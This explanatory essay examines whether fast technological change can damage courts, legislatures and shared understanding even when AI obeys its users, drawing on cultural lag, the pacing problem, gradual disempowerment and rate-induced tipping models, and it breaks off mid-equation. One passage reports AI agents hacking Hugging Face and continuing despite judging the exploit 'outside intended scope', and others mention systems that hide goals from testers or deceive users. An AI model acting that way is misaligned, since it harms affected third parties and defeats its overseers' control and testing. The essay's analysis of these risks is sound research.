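# Can rapid technological change undermine institutions and shared understanding even when AI systems do what they are told?

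## What the claim says and where it came from

Laws, courts and government agencies usually change more slowly than the technology around them. American accident law is an example. In the early nineteenth century most Americans worked on farms or with hand tools, and serious accidents at work were rare. An injured worker who wanted money had to sue for negligence and prove in court who was at fault. That was good enough while accidents were few. Railways, mines and steam-driven factories then spread, and by 1913 industrial accidents were killing about 25,000 Americans a year. The courts still treated each injury as a private dispute. From 1841 they had also given employers new defences, so a worker could lose the case if he had accepted the risks along with the job, had been careless himself, or had been injured by a fellow worker. New York's labour department looked into 902 accidents and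 found that 44 per cent of the injured had received nothing, not even their medical expenses. Workmen's compensation, which gives injured workers a set payment without a lawsuit, was a better rule. Germany had such a scheme in 1884, but most American states adopted one only between 1910 and 1920.

Some researchers now make a broader claim of this kind about technology in general and artificial intelligence (AI) in particular. They argue that technology can damage laws, courts, legislatures, science and public debate by changing faster than they can adapt. In their view, this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, because the damage comes from how quickly the systems arrive and spread.

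### Rate, level and direction

An institution here is a lasting body or set of rules through which people decide, settle disputes or check facts. Examples are courts, legislatures and scientific peer review, in which researchers check one another's work before publication. Collective sense-making is the wider process by which a society finds out what is happening and reaches an account shared widely enough to act on. An institution's adaptation rate is how fast it can adjust its rules, skills and capacity to new conditions. Its adaptation gap is how far the conditions it faces differ from those that suit it.

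The claim concerns the rate of change, which is easy to confuse with the level (how far something has changed) and the direction (what it is changing towards). If a town with 1,000 schoolchildren and 1,000 school places grows to 2,000 schoolchildren, the level is the doubling, the direction is whether the new children are infants or teenagers, who need different kinds of school, and the rate is how many arrive each year.

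Suppose the town can add 100 places a year, which is its adaptation rate. If the children arrive evenly over ten years, the town never runs short. If they arrive over two years, the town has built only 200 places by the end of the second year, so it is 800 short and needs another eight years to catch up. Either way the town ends the decade with 2,000 children and 2,000 places, but in the second case it has ten years of crowded classrooms, only because the children arrived faster.

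### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that technology is outrunning institutions can mean quite different things.

The mildest version of the claim is that slow institutions react late and people suffer harm in the meantime. In the town, children sit in crowded rooms until the builders catch up. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives a real example, the cluster of deaths in New York City in the late nineteenth century as alternating-current power lines spread without regulation. Almost nobody disputes that such harm happens. Srivathsan Karanai Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, a feature for actuaries, goes further and calls it normal for innovation to come first and rules to follow. Part of the delay is deliberate, because early rules might stifle a useful technology and many new technologies fizzle out before they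 need any rules. Some of the harm therefore happens because regulators are waiting until they can make better rules.

In a stronger version of the claim, fast change damages the institution's ability to decide and learn. Suppose the crowding drives teachers out, so the town can no longer open even 100 places a year. The adaptation rate has then fallen, and waiting no longer closes the gap. For a court, the equivalent would be a surge in cases that takes up the time judges need to work out how to handle the surge. For shared understanding, it would be events that follow each other so quickly that people never settle what happened in one before the next arrives.

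The strongest version of the claim adds that the damage can be lasting or catastrophic. In the school example, the system does not recover even after the children stop arriving. For a whole society, Clarke and Whittlestone say the result could be a global catastrophe, human extinction, or the "lock-in" of some feature of the world, such as a totalitarian regime, for an extremely long time. One route to disaster they describe does not require damaged capacity. AI speeds up science, science produces something like an easily made pathogen, and governance responds too late, even though the institutions involved may be working well. But that disaster depends largely on how dangerous the pathogen is, and only partly on speed.

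Both sides therefore agree that institutions respond late. The dispute is about whether rapid change damages their capacity and whether that damage lasts. There is plenty of evidence that laws arrive late, but it does not settle either question.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the idea its first well-known name, "cultural lag", in 1922, and workmen's compensation was his main test case. He separated material culture (machines, buildings, goods) from "adaptive culture" (the customs, laws and forms of government by which people adjust to material conditions). Material conditions tend to change first, and adaptive culture follows after a delay. Ogburn tried to measure the delay by dating the change in conditions and the change in the rule, then showing that the rule fit conditions less well between those dates than before or after.

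Most industrial states had workers' compensation laws around 1915. Ogburn found it much harder to date when the need for them arose, because nobody had counted early industrial accidents. He took a death rate from 1913, about one per thousand workers, and applied it to the three and a half million men who worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. That gave 3,500 deaths a year, which he thought ample reason for a compensation law. Allowing for the growth of industry before then, he dated the need to between 1850 and 1870 and estimated the lag at about half a century.

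The method's weakness is that it relies on a judgement about when a law *ought* to have changed, which a census can't count as it counts railways and factory hands. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the idea, reports that critics attacked cultural lag as subjective, but that many intellectuals kept using it because it let them take sides on social questions while appearing to measure something.

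The case is also hard to use as evidence about speed. Ogburn's own figures show American industry growing gradually. He attributed the delay to state legislatures, most of which met only every two years, and to the tendency of reforms for one class to stall when others must pay for them. Neither reason has much to do with the pace of machinery. Lack of knowledge didn't cause the delay either, since the states could have copied the German scheme. All this looks more like a low adaptation rate than a fast technology. Ogburn also didn't claim that the lag wrecked anything. He thought societies can carry on through considerable maladjustment, though not as well as they might.

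Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) made a stronger claim than Ogburn's. Toffler, a journalist turned futurist, compared the pace of change with the pace at which human beings can respond, whereas Ogburn had compared the speeds of different parts of society. Toffler used "future shock" for the stress and disorientation caused by too much change in too short a time. He also separated the rate of change from its direction, complaining that research on change concentrates on the destinations and neglects "the speed of the journey". (In 1944, the economic historian Karl Polanyi had made a similar point about the enclosure of English farmland.) Toffler warned that unless people learned to control the rate of change, they faced "a massive adaptational breakdown".

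Toffler had little support for that warning and was fairly open about it. In the introduction, he concedes that no adequate theory of adaptation existed and defends using anecdote and informed opinion where hard data were missing. In APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), another futurist judged that people had turned out more adaptive and resilient than Toffler forecast, but allowed that one could argue the opposite. That judgement is no better supported than Toffler's warning, but the general breakdown he feared did not visibly happen when he expected it to.

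The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) connected the idea of slow institutions to exponential growth. The book presents a computer model of population, industry and resources, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which continued growth exceeds what the planet can support. In a closing commentary, the executive committee of the Club of Rome, the international group that sponsored the work, called for "social innovation to match technical change" and for radical reform of institutions up to the level of world politics. Exponential growth leaves less and less time for a late correction, which makes the worry about slow institutions stronger than it was in Ogburn. But the committee's view of institutions was its own conviction, which the model did not test. The committee admitted that the model covered only the material side of human life, because nobody had managed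 to devise valid social elements for it.

The same is true of a later work in this tradition, *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (Pueyo, 2019). Pueyo argues that attempts to sustain growth through ever-accelerating innovation run into the limited reaction capacity of people and institutions. However, the paper's equations describe energy efficiency and include innovation only as a source of it. The argument about reaction capacity is separate from the equations.

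David Collingridge explained in 1980 why acting earlier is not a simple remedy. Early in a technology's life it is easy to control, but nobody yet knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, it has become part of the economy and is hard to control. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. The useful time to act is after people have learned enough about the technology and before it is too entrenched to alter. If a technology spreads faster and research on its effects does not speed up to match, that period gets shorter and may vanish.

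Legal scholars supplied the name now in common use. In 2011 Gary Marchant and co-authors wrote of the "pacing problem": technology develops faster than the law and oversight that govern it. Clarke and Whittlestone list four causes:

- Developers know more about their technology than the officials who govern it.
- Technology companies can pay more and so attract better staff.
- Interest groups lobby to keep arrangements that suit them.
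- Good rules require people to anticipate effects that are hard to foresee.

Pay and lobbying would hold lawmakers back no matter how slowly the technology changed. A wide adaptation gap can therefore exist even when technology changes at an ordinary pace, as apparently happened with American accident law.

Karanai Margan describes how a firm's rapid growth can limit which rules are possible, as well as delay them. Some firms deliberately enter a business where the law is unclear or against them, grow quickly, and then use their customers as a lobby. Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick is the standard example. If Uber had grown slowly, a regulator could have acted while it was small. Once a firm has millions of users, banning it is politically difficult. This goes somewhat beyond a late response, although the regulator's ability to think and decide is still intact.

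The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes the mismatch for AI: the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The measured size of this difference is a separate matter. The report's "evidence dilemma", which is close to Collingridge's, is that policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. The report also says that the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI. This goes only part of the way to the damaged-capacity claim, because failing to build capacity quickly is different from losing existing capacity.

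Its main example is rules that set a developer's duties by the amount of computing power used to train a model. Since lawmakers chose the thresholds in these rules, developers have found that they can also improve results by using more computing power each time a model runs, so a threshold based on training alone may miss some capable systems. The report presents this as a case of technology overtaking policy, which it is, but the problem also comes from the direction of the change. The thresholds would have fitted badly even if the new technique had taken twenty years to arrive, though lawmakers would then have had time to replace them.

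### Telling speed from size

Nearly all the evidence has that ambiguity, because fast change is usually also large change. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, which is a fact about size, and that people took up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, which is a fact about speed. If a court or a newspaper then does worse, either could be responsible. Similarly, nineteenth-century machines maimed people because they were dangerous and numerous. The speed of their arrival could at most explain why the law was still not ready for them.

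As in the school example, a clean test would compare the same change at two speeds and to the same final level, but history seldom provides such a comparison. An imperfect substitute is to wait until the change stops and see whether the trouble goes away. If it does, the rate was probably to blame, since the new conditions remain and the institution now copes with them. If the trouble stays, the result is much harder to interpret. The new conditions may be bad for the institution at any speed, or the speed may have caused lasting damage, as the strongest version of the claim predicts.

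Comparing countries looks more promising because adoption of AI is very uneven. In some countries more than half the population uses it, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent. But on any given date, the countries that adopted AI fastest mostly also use it most, so comparing countries on the same date again fails to separate the effects of speed from those of the level of use. Researchers would have to compare countries that took different lengths of time to reach the same level of use, and the slower countries have not yet reached the level of the faster ones.

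## How this differs from misaligned AI

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals of their own. People who worry about the speed of technological change expect damage to institutions and shared understanding even if engineers solve that problem completely.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "intent alignment" for what the engineers would have to achieve. He said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, and misaligned otherwise. His example of misalignment is a system trying to make the distant future contain a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish.

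Because the definition is about what a system is trying to do, an aligned system can still make mistakes. If it buys someone apples because it wrongly believes she prefers them to oranges, it is aligned but badly informed. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a fully aligned system will also pursue bad outcomes if the people it serves have thoughtless or malicious goals.

### If every system obeyed

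Suppose every AI system does exactly what its lawful user asks. No system lies, hides a goal or exceeds its instructions, and nobody uses one to commit a crime. If AI keeps improving and spreading as fast as it does now, several things could still go wrong.

Bringing a lawsuit used to take so much time or money that many people with middling cases did not bother. Now AI can write a good claim in minutes for anyone who asks. Each claim is honest and each claimant is within her rights, but the number of judges has not grown. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes the general problem. Many institutions rely on large-scale action normally taking a lot of time, money or labour, and AI can remove that protection.

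A legislature could fail in a different way, without any AI system disobeying anyone or any firm breaking a rule. It might require every advertisement written by AI to carry a label and give firms two years to prepare. During those two years, companies might mostly stop writing advertisements and instead pay for chatbots to recommend their products in conversation, so the law would be obsolete by the time it took effect.

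In a referendum campaign, both sides could lawfully have AI systems make thousands of short films, each for a small group of voters. None of the films would need to contain a false statement. But voters and journalists would have no experience of such a campaign, and by the time they had learned how to judge it, the next one might work quite differently.

These are invented cases, so they are not evidence that such things happen. They show only that perfect obedience would not rule them out.

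### Two tests

Nor do the invented cases establish that speed would be to blame. Two questions help to sort them:

- Would the harm remain if the AI systems were perfectly obedient?
- Would the harm shrink if the same change took five times as long?

The claim about speed needs a yes to both.

On the second question, the court is like the town that ran short of school places, except that the cases it cannot hear pile up. Suppose the court decides 1,000 cases a year and can add capacity for another 200 each year, while AI raises the number of new cases from 1,000 a year to 3,000. If the rise takes ten years, no backlog forms. If it takes two, the court still needs until the tenth year to match the flow of new cases, and by then 8,000 old cases are waiting, all because the rise was faster. Those cases would take more than two and a half years to decide even at the court's new capacity, and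 it will never clear them unless it keeps expanding.

The answer changes if the court can never afford to decide more than 1,500 cases a year. It will then fall behind at either speed because of the volume of cases. The headline "AI floods courts" could describe both situations.

The labelling law fits the claim better. If conversational advertising had taken ten years to replace written advertising, the law would have worked for a while and the legislature would have had time to amend it.

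Misaligned systems can also do harm that depends on speed, or harm that does not, which gives four combinations:

| | Fast: the harm depends on speed | Slow: the harm would come anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Obedient AI** | New cases triple in two years and the court cannot expand in time | Firms and governments replace people with AI until they no longer need them |
| **Misaligned AI** | A developer releases a system before testers discover that it deceives users | A system hides its real goal so well that longer testing would not reveal it |

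Only the court in the top left illustrates the claim about speed. The boundaries are not sharp, since extra time usually helps a little with anything.

Predictive policing is a better-studied example of software that causes harm while doing what it is told. Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues (2018) on programs that send police to the areas where officers have observed the most crime. More officers in an area observe more crime there, so the program sends still more of them. This feedback can grow unchecked even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go. The harm comes from the feedback between patrols and records, which does not depend on how quickly police forces adopted the software.

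In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann reports that the evaluation organisation METR described this as a "misalignment incident" because the agents had recognised that nobody intended the attack and carried on. One agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that its peers were doing it. These agents exceeded their authority, so the incident is not evidence of what happens when AI systems do what they are told.

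### Accident, misuse and structure

Harm from obedient AI systems does not fit well into the usual categories of AI risk. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most analysts recognised two kinds of danger: accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. They objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. A technology can also create structural risk, a third kind of danger, by changing people's incentives and relations with one another so that competent and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set off the snow.

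Their historical example is the railways of 1914. Armies depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation, this helped cause the First World War and widen it. The trains worked just as intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but even if they mattered a great deal, the example isn't one of rapid technological change, because European countries had been building railways for some eighty years. Mobilisation would have been just as fast if engineers had taken twice as long to lay the track.

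Another of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples depends only partly on how quickly AI develops. Countries with nuclear weapons deter attack by keeping some of them where they would survive a first strike, such as on submarines. If AI let an enemy track those submarines, a country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. That pressure comes from what AI can do, so it would exist even if the technology arrived slowly. But a slow arrival would give governments more time to agree on limits, as they did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention as a success.

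The claim about speed covers only part of structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also include monopolies, lost privacy and the replacement of workers by machines, all of which could develop slowly.

### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known argument that obedient AI could lead to catastrophe is about the replacement of people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. Part of the answer is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on these systems' need for people to make them work. Companies make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. Governments pay for schools and grant political rights partly because they need skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers to carry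 out his orders, and they may refuse.

If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, the dependence disappears. Firms that keep close human oversight lose business to firms that do not. Wages make up a shrinking share of the economy, so consumers have less influence over what it produces. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and can be less responsive because they hardly need to tax anyone.

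Remedies in one area can cause problems in another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to depend on it at a time when it no longer needs them. At the end of the process, people could no longer influence any important outcome and might struggle to obtain land or energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

Rapid technological change can undermine institutions and shared understanding even when AI systems do what they are told. The drift can occur, they write, "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

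The damage comes mostly from replacing people, not from the speed of the change. If a country took a hundred years to replace its workers, officials and soldiers, its government would end up needing them as little as if it had replaced them quickly. Similarly, the government of a rentier state with oil revenue can neglect its taxpayers for as long as the oil lasts, however gradually the wells opened.

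Kulveit and colleagues do raise speed as a concern in two places. They say that AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, which would leave heavily regulated human workers competing with barely regulated machines. They also worry that AI could produce and test new forms of persuasion faster than people develop resistance to them. Over a few decades people have slowly learned to be wary of spam, online radicalisation and propaganda bots, habits that Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies". They argue that outpacing these defences would be harmful even if human tastes still decided which ideas spread. They present this risk from speed itself as a distinct one, but they don't measure how fast people learn or how fast the threats change.

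Speed might also matter to the rest of the argument. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but he reads history as showing that people have repeatedly contested and redirected technologies. If he is right, opponents would have time to organise against a slow replacement but might not against a fast one.

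Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail because firms and countries that resist would lose ground to competitors that don't. Extra time does little to help against this competitive pressure unless people use it to reach an agreement that also binds their competitors.

### Would an aligned AI prevent the damage?

Someone might object that a truly aligned AI would notice the harm to institutions and help to prevent it. A good lawyer does not file everything a client asks for, and a good AI system might warn its user that a hundred extra motions will clog a court she also needs. Whether this works as an objection depends on whom the AI is aligned with, and researchers use the word in different ways. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings:

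- *Task reliability*: a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do.
- *Social judiciousness*: a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create, prolong or worsen undesirable trends in society.
- *Takeover avoidance*: a system is misaligned if it works towards undesirable effects in the world. The worry here is about powerful future systems that escape human control.

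Some definitions of misalignment cover the intentions of more than one group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a misaligned system as one that tends to conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

Under social judiciousness, an AI system that contributes to an undesirable trend, such as damage to institutions, is misaligned by definition, even if it does what it is told. If AI-written claims swamp a court, the systems that wrote them count as misaligned, however faithfully they served the claimants. Classifying them this way does not reduce the court's backlog.

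Inferring misalignment from bad outcomes also makes the word less useful. Großmann points out that people could then explain any failure as misalignment, and no observation could prove them wrong. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Given what people knew then, its action would have seemed aligned. If transformers later did severe harm to society, someone who judged by results would have to say that the system had been misaligned all along.

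Another problem with a wide definition is that somebody has to decide what society's considered interests are. If an AI system refused to write a lawful claim in order to spare the court, it could keep a tenant with a good case from being heard, and legislatures normally decide who may sue. Großmann discusses a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling (2025) to align AI with principles produced by a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but replies that it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. Such a process would also be an institution with its own adaptation rate. If AI changed faster than the process could reach conclusions, developers would be aligning their systems with outdated answers.

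Intent alignment is narrower, because each system serves its own user. Under that definition, the objection becomes a factual question about whether obedient systems would protect the institutions around them. There are reasons to doubt that they would. A system that works for one claimant handles one case and may have no information about the thousands of other people suing at the same time. Even if it does and passes this on to her, she has little reason to hold back. Her claim adds almost nothing to the backlog, and if her opponent files fifty motions while she files two, she may lose. Everyone involved could prefer a working court and still ask for the documents that overload it.

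Better AI performance could even add to judges' workload, because competent claims take longer to read than clumsy ones, which a judge can throw out at a glance. Progress on task reliability would then make things worse by the standard of social judiciousness. Jha and colleagues argue that the different ideals of alignment do conflict in this way, and that researchers should stop treating them as one goal.

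The court can use AI too. Its clerks could use it to sort claims, spot duplicates and summarise arguments, which would raise the court's adaptation rate. Much then depends on whether courts adopt these tools as quickly as claimants do. A claimant can start immediately, whereas a court may have to buy software, change its rules and decide how far judges may rely on the results. These obstacles are a reason to expect courts to adopt AI later than claimants, but not to expect the delay to be permanent.

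In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Noema, Weyl, Evans and White use the term "reverse alignment" for redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that a society can use AI safely. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system can cause serious harm in democracies, economies and legal systems that are not ready for it, and that funders spend only a tiny fraction as much on readiness as on making AI more capable. Their suggestions include AI-assisted screening of court cases under human supervision.

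Weyl and colleagues blame the speed of AI progress more than their examples justify. They open with a US government order that the AI company Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled the models for every customer. They take this as a sign that AI is advancing far faster than the institutions that govern it. But the government got a drastic result in less than a day, so if the episode reveals a weakness, it is probably that the rules were poorly prepared, not that anyone acted too slowly.

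The dangers they list also depend on speed to different degrees. One is that AI lets states monitor people cheaply and centralise control, which comes from what the technology can do and would be a danger at any pace. Another, that firms will reorganise work faster than people can retrain or move, depends more directly on speed.

### When both problems occur together

The two problems are separate, but a society could have both at once, and each would make the other harder to handle.

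Haste leaves less time to find out whether a system is misaligned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a simpler case of pressure compromising safety, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

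The car had no hidden goal, and the pressure came from rivalry and office politics more than from the pace of technology. But similar pressure could lead a developer of more capable systems to cut short the tests that might reveal a hidden goal.

Rapid adoption adds to the danger because even rare faults occur often when many people use a system. A fault that appears once in a million uses is hard to find in testing, but it will occur about ten times a day in a product with ten million daily uses. If the product takes years to reach that level of use, its developer can find the fault while it still affects few people.

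Weakened institutions are, in turn, worse at overseeing AI. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) treats this problem as central to AI safety. It argues that dangerous industries stay safe despite mistakes because people can report them, contest decisions and learn from failures. If AI makes this harder, even a modest error rate can make an institution fragile. For example, a regulator with a two-year backlog of complaints will take longer to discover that a system is deceiving its users. The paper recommends that every safety review assess whether an AI system improves or degrades an institution's capacity to correct errors.

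When misalignment and rapid change both contribute to a failure, it is hard to say afterwards which to blame. Suppose a company tests a deceptive system for one month instead of six, and an overloaded regulator then misses the first complaints. Better alignment would have prevented the harm, and a slower release might have too. Such a case would be good evidence that haste makes misaligned AI more dangerous. It would be much weaker evidence that haste damages institutions when the AI is obedient, unless the regulator's overload had nothing to do with misalignment and would have been smaller at a slower pace.

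## Mathematical models in which speed alone causes failure

A mathematical model can simulate the same change at two speeds, a comparison that historical records seldom provide. Since about 2010, mathematicians have studied systems that survive every stage of a change if it happens slowly but fail if it happens too fast. They call this rate-induced tipping, and the speed above which it happens is the critical rate. Most of their work concerns the climate and ecosystems, but a few researchers have applied the idea to institutions.

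Some nerve cells fire only if the voltage rises fast enough. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2023), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, describe how these cells adjust to a slow rise and stay quiet even when the voltage becomes very high.

### Level, shock and speed

In everyday speech, a tipping point is a level, such as the weight at which a shelf breaks. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguished three ways in which a system can suddenly leave its usual state:

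- *Bifurcation-induced tipping*: conditions cross a critical level at which the usual state disappears or becomes unstable. The system tips however slowly conditions reach that level.
- *Noise-induced tipping*: random shocks push the system out of its usual state.
- *Rate-induced tipping*: the usual state still exists, but it shifts as conditions change, and the system can't keep up with it.

In *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023) compare a system to a ball resting in a valley beside a hill. If conditions reach a critical level, the valley flattens out and the ball has nowhere to rest. A random shock can also knock the ball over the hill. In the third case, rate-induced tipping, the whole landscape slides sideways. If it slides slowly, the ball rolls along with the valley. If it slides quickly, the hilltop passes beneath the ball,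 which then rolls down the far side even though the valley is as deep as ever.

The court that can never decide more than 1,500 cases a year has a critical level, because its backlog grows whenever filings stay above 1,500, however slowly they reached that number. The claim that speed alone can cause failure holds only for institutions that behave like the ball on the sliding landscape.

Ashwin and colleagues produced all three kinds of tipping in one simple climate model. The model tracks only the average temperature of an ocean-covered planet, which gains heat from sunlight and loses it to space. Ice reflects sunlight, so cooling can cause more cooling. When they gradually reduced the sunlight, the planet's warm state eventually disappeared. Random fluctuations could also push the planet out of that state. To test the effect of speed, they changed how strongly the planet reflects sunlight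 from one fixed setting to another, choosing settings so that a warm state existed throughout. The temperature strayed but recovered when the rate was 0.18 per year, and never recovered when it was 0.19, although both changes began and ended at the same settings.

They also showed that a system under steady change trails behind its ideal state by a distance equal to the speed of the change divided by the strength of the system's recovery. The system tips if that distance exceeds what it can tolerate.

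### A model with an adaptation rate

*Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues, 2023) turns this rule into a model meant to cover anything that adapts, from coral reefs to governments. In the model, *E* is the environment, *e* is the conditions that would suit the system best, and *x* is how well the system is doing. For a court, *E* might be the kind and number of cases people bring, *e* the caseload its rules and staff can handle, and *x* the quality of its decisions.

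The first equation describes adaptation:

de/dt = a(E − e)

The left side is the speed at which *e* changes, *E* − *e* is the adaptation gap, and *a* is the adaptation rate. If *a* is 1 and the gap is 0.5, the institution adapts at a speed of 0.5. It adapts faster the further behind it is, unlike the town that could add only 100 school places a year however many children were waiting.

The second equation describes what the gap does to performance:

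dx/dt = −x² + 1 − (E − e)²

With no gap, an institution whose performance *x* is 1 stays there. If a shock lowers *x* to 0.5, the right-hand side is positive and the institution recovers. Below −1, the right-hand side is negative, so *x* keeps falling forever. A gap reduces the right-hand side by the square of the gap's size. If the gap stays above 1, performance falls without limit from any starting point.

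If the environment changes steadily at speed *r*, the gap widens at that speed, while adaptation narrows it at a rate of *a* times its size. The two effects balance when the gap equals *r*/*a*. The institution can tolerate a gap below 1, so if the change never stops, the critical rate is *a*.

| Speed of change (r) | Adaptation rate (a) | Gap | Performance (x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | Settles at 0.5 | Settles near 0.87 |
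| 0.9 | 1 | Settles at 0.9 | Settles near 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 1 | Passes 1 at about t = 1.1 | Collapses if the change continues |
| 1.5 | 2 | Settles at 0.75 | Settles near 0.66 |

In the last row, doubling the adaptation rate saves an institution that would otherwise collapse.

To isolate the effect of speed, let the environment change by a total of 6 at two different speeds, with *a* = 1. At a speed of 0.5, the change takes 12 units of time. The institution performs slightly below its best during the change and recovers fully afterwards. At a speed of 1.5, the change takes 4 units, and *x* passes −1 after about 3. After the change stops, the institution keeps adapting until it fits the new environment perfectly, but its performance continues to fall.

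In the slow case, institutions are late and some harm follows, which matches the mildest version of the claim. The damage in the fast case outlasts the change, as in the strongest version. But that damage is permanent because the second equation contains nothing that could raise *x* once it is below −1. A real government might appoint new judges and rebuild a ruined court. Wieczorek and colleagues show that rate-induced tipping can also be reversible, with the system moving far from its usual state and later returning.

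Change below the critical rate also weakens the institution. At a speed of 0.9, performance falls to 0.44 and the point of no return rises from −1 to −0.44. A shock that lowers *x* by 0.9 would then destroy the institution, though in an unchanging environment it could survive a shock twice as large. Someone investigating the collapse would probably blame the shock rather than the speed of change that made the institution vulnerable to it.

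### Why a small change is safe at any speed

If the environment changes by less than 1 in total, the gap cannot reach 1, even if all the change happens at once. An institution in good condition will do worse for a while and then recover, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out. It can also survive a gap somewhat larger than 1 if the gap closes soon enough. For *a* = 1, solving the equations shows that an institution that starts at full performance survives any change smaller than about 2.4, even an instantaneous one.

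For larger changes, speed matters, and the critical speed falls as the total change grows. At a speed of 1.5, the institution can no longer recover once the environment has changed by about 4. If the change is very large, any speed much above 1 is too fast. Ritchie and colleagues find the same pattern in a different model. Collapse in these models therefore requires a change that is both large and fast. To show that an institution is in danger, one must know how far its conditions will shift as well as how fast people are adopting a technology.

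The speed that matters is how fast the institution's conditions change, which can be very different from how fast the technology changes. Wieczorek and colleagues note that even a slowly changing input can change too fast for a system whose ideal state is very sensitive to it. Suppose AI systems get slightly better at legal writing each year. For several years the claims they write are too poor to file, so the court's caseload is unaffected. Then one more small improvement makes the claims good enough, and the number of cases abruptly triples, even though the technology has improved at a steady pace.

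Reversing a change too quickly can also cause failure. Ritchie and colleagues describe "return tipping", in which someone reverses a change because a system is nearing a critical level, and the speed of the reversal tips the system over. A court that had spent ten years reorganising its work around AI would face another rapid change if a government banned the software overnight.

### Institutions that depend on one another

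In the model of a single institution, *a* is constant, so poor performance does not slow adaptation. The model therefore leaves out the middle version of the claim, in which rapid change damages an institution's ability to decide and learn.

Vasconcelos and colleagues add this by linking many systems in a network. Each system's adaptation rate now depends on how many neighbours it has and how healthy they are. A neighbour at *x* = 1 gives full support, one at 0 gives half, and one below −1 gives none. A system with half the average number of links adapts at half the average rate if all its neighbours are healthy.

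One example is a network of ten systems whose average adaptation rate is 1. The environment changes at a rate of 0.7, which a single system with an adaptation rate of 1 would survive. But the poorly connected systems in the network adapt more slowly than average and fail first. Each failure slows the adaptation of neighbouring systems, so more of them fail. The best-connected systems, the hubs, last longest and collapse after losing the smaller systems that supported them.

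Vasconcelos and colleagues repeated the experiment on 30 computer-generated networks of 1,000 systems each. Above a certain speed, every system in every network failed. In a narrow range just below that speed, around 0.475, some networks survived and others collapsed. A typical system could withstand more than twice that speed if its adaptation rate stayed at 1.

National newspapers, for example, often pick up stories from local papers. If a rapid change in advertising closed the local papers, the national ones might look healthy for some time before they ran short of stories. In such a network, the condition of the most prominent institutions would be a poor guide to the danger to the network.

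This order of failure depends on the assumption that links only help. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that links may also transmit shocks, in which case well-connected systems could fail sooner. For example, a national newspaper might repeat a false story from a local one.

### Fast opinion and slow elections

In *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2017) models democracy directly and argues that delay can cause voters and governments to overcorrect repeatedly. A similar cycle can occur when someone adjusts a shower with a long pipe. Because the water responds late, they turn the tap too far when it is cold, are scalded, and then turn it too far back. Small adjustments would let the temperature settle, but large ones keep overshooting.

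His two variables are *D*, the state of democracy, and *V*, the values of the electorate. With times in years, and both variables scaled so that they balance at 1, the equations are:

4 dD/dt = V(t − T) − D

15 dV/dt = σ(D) − V

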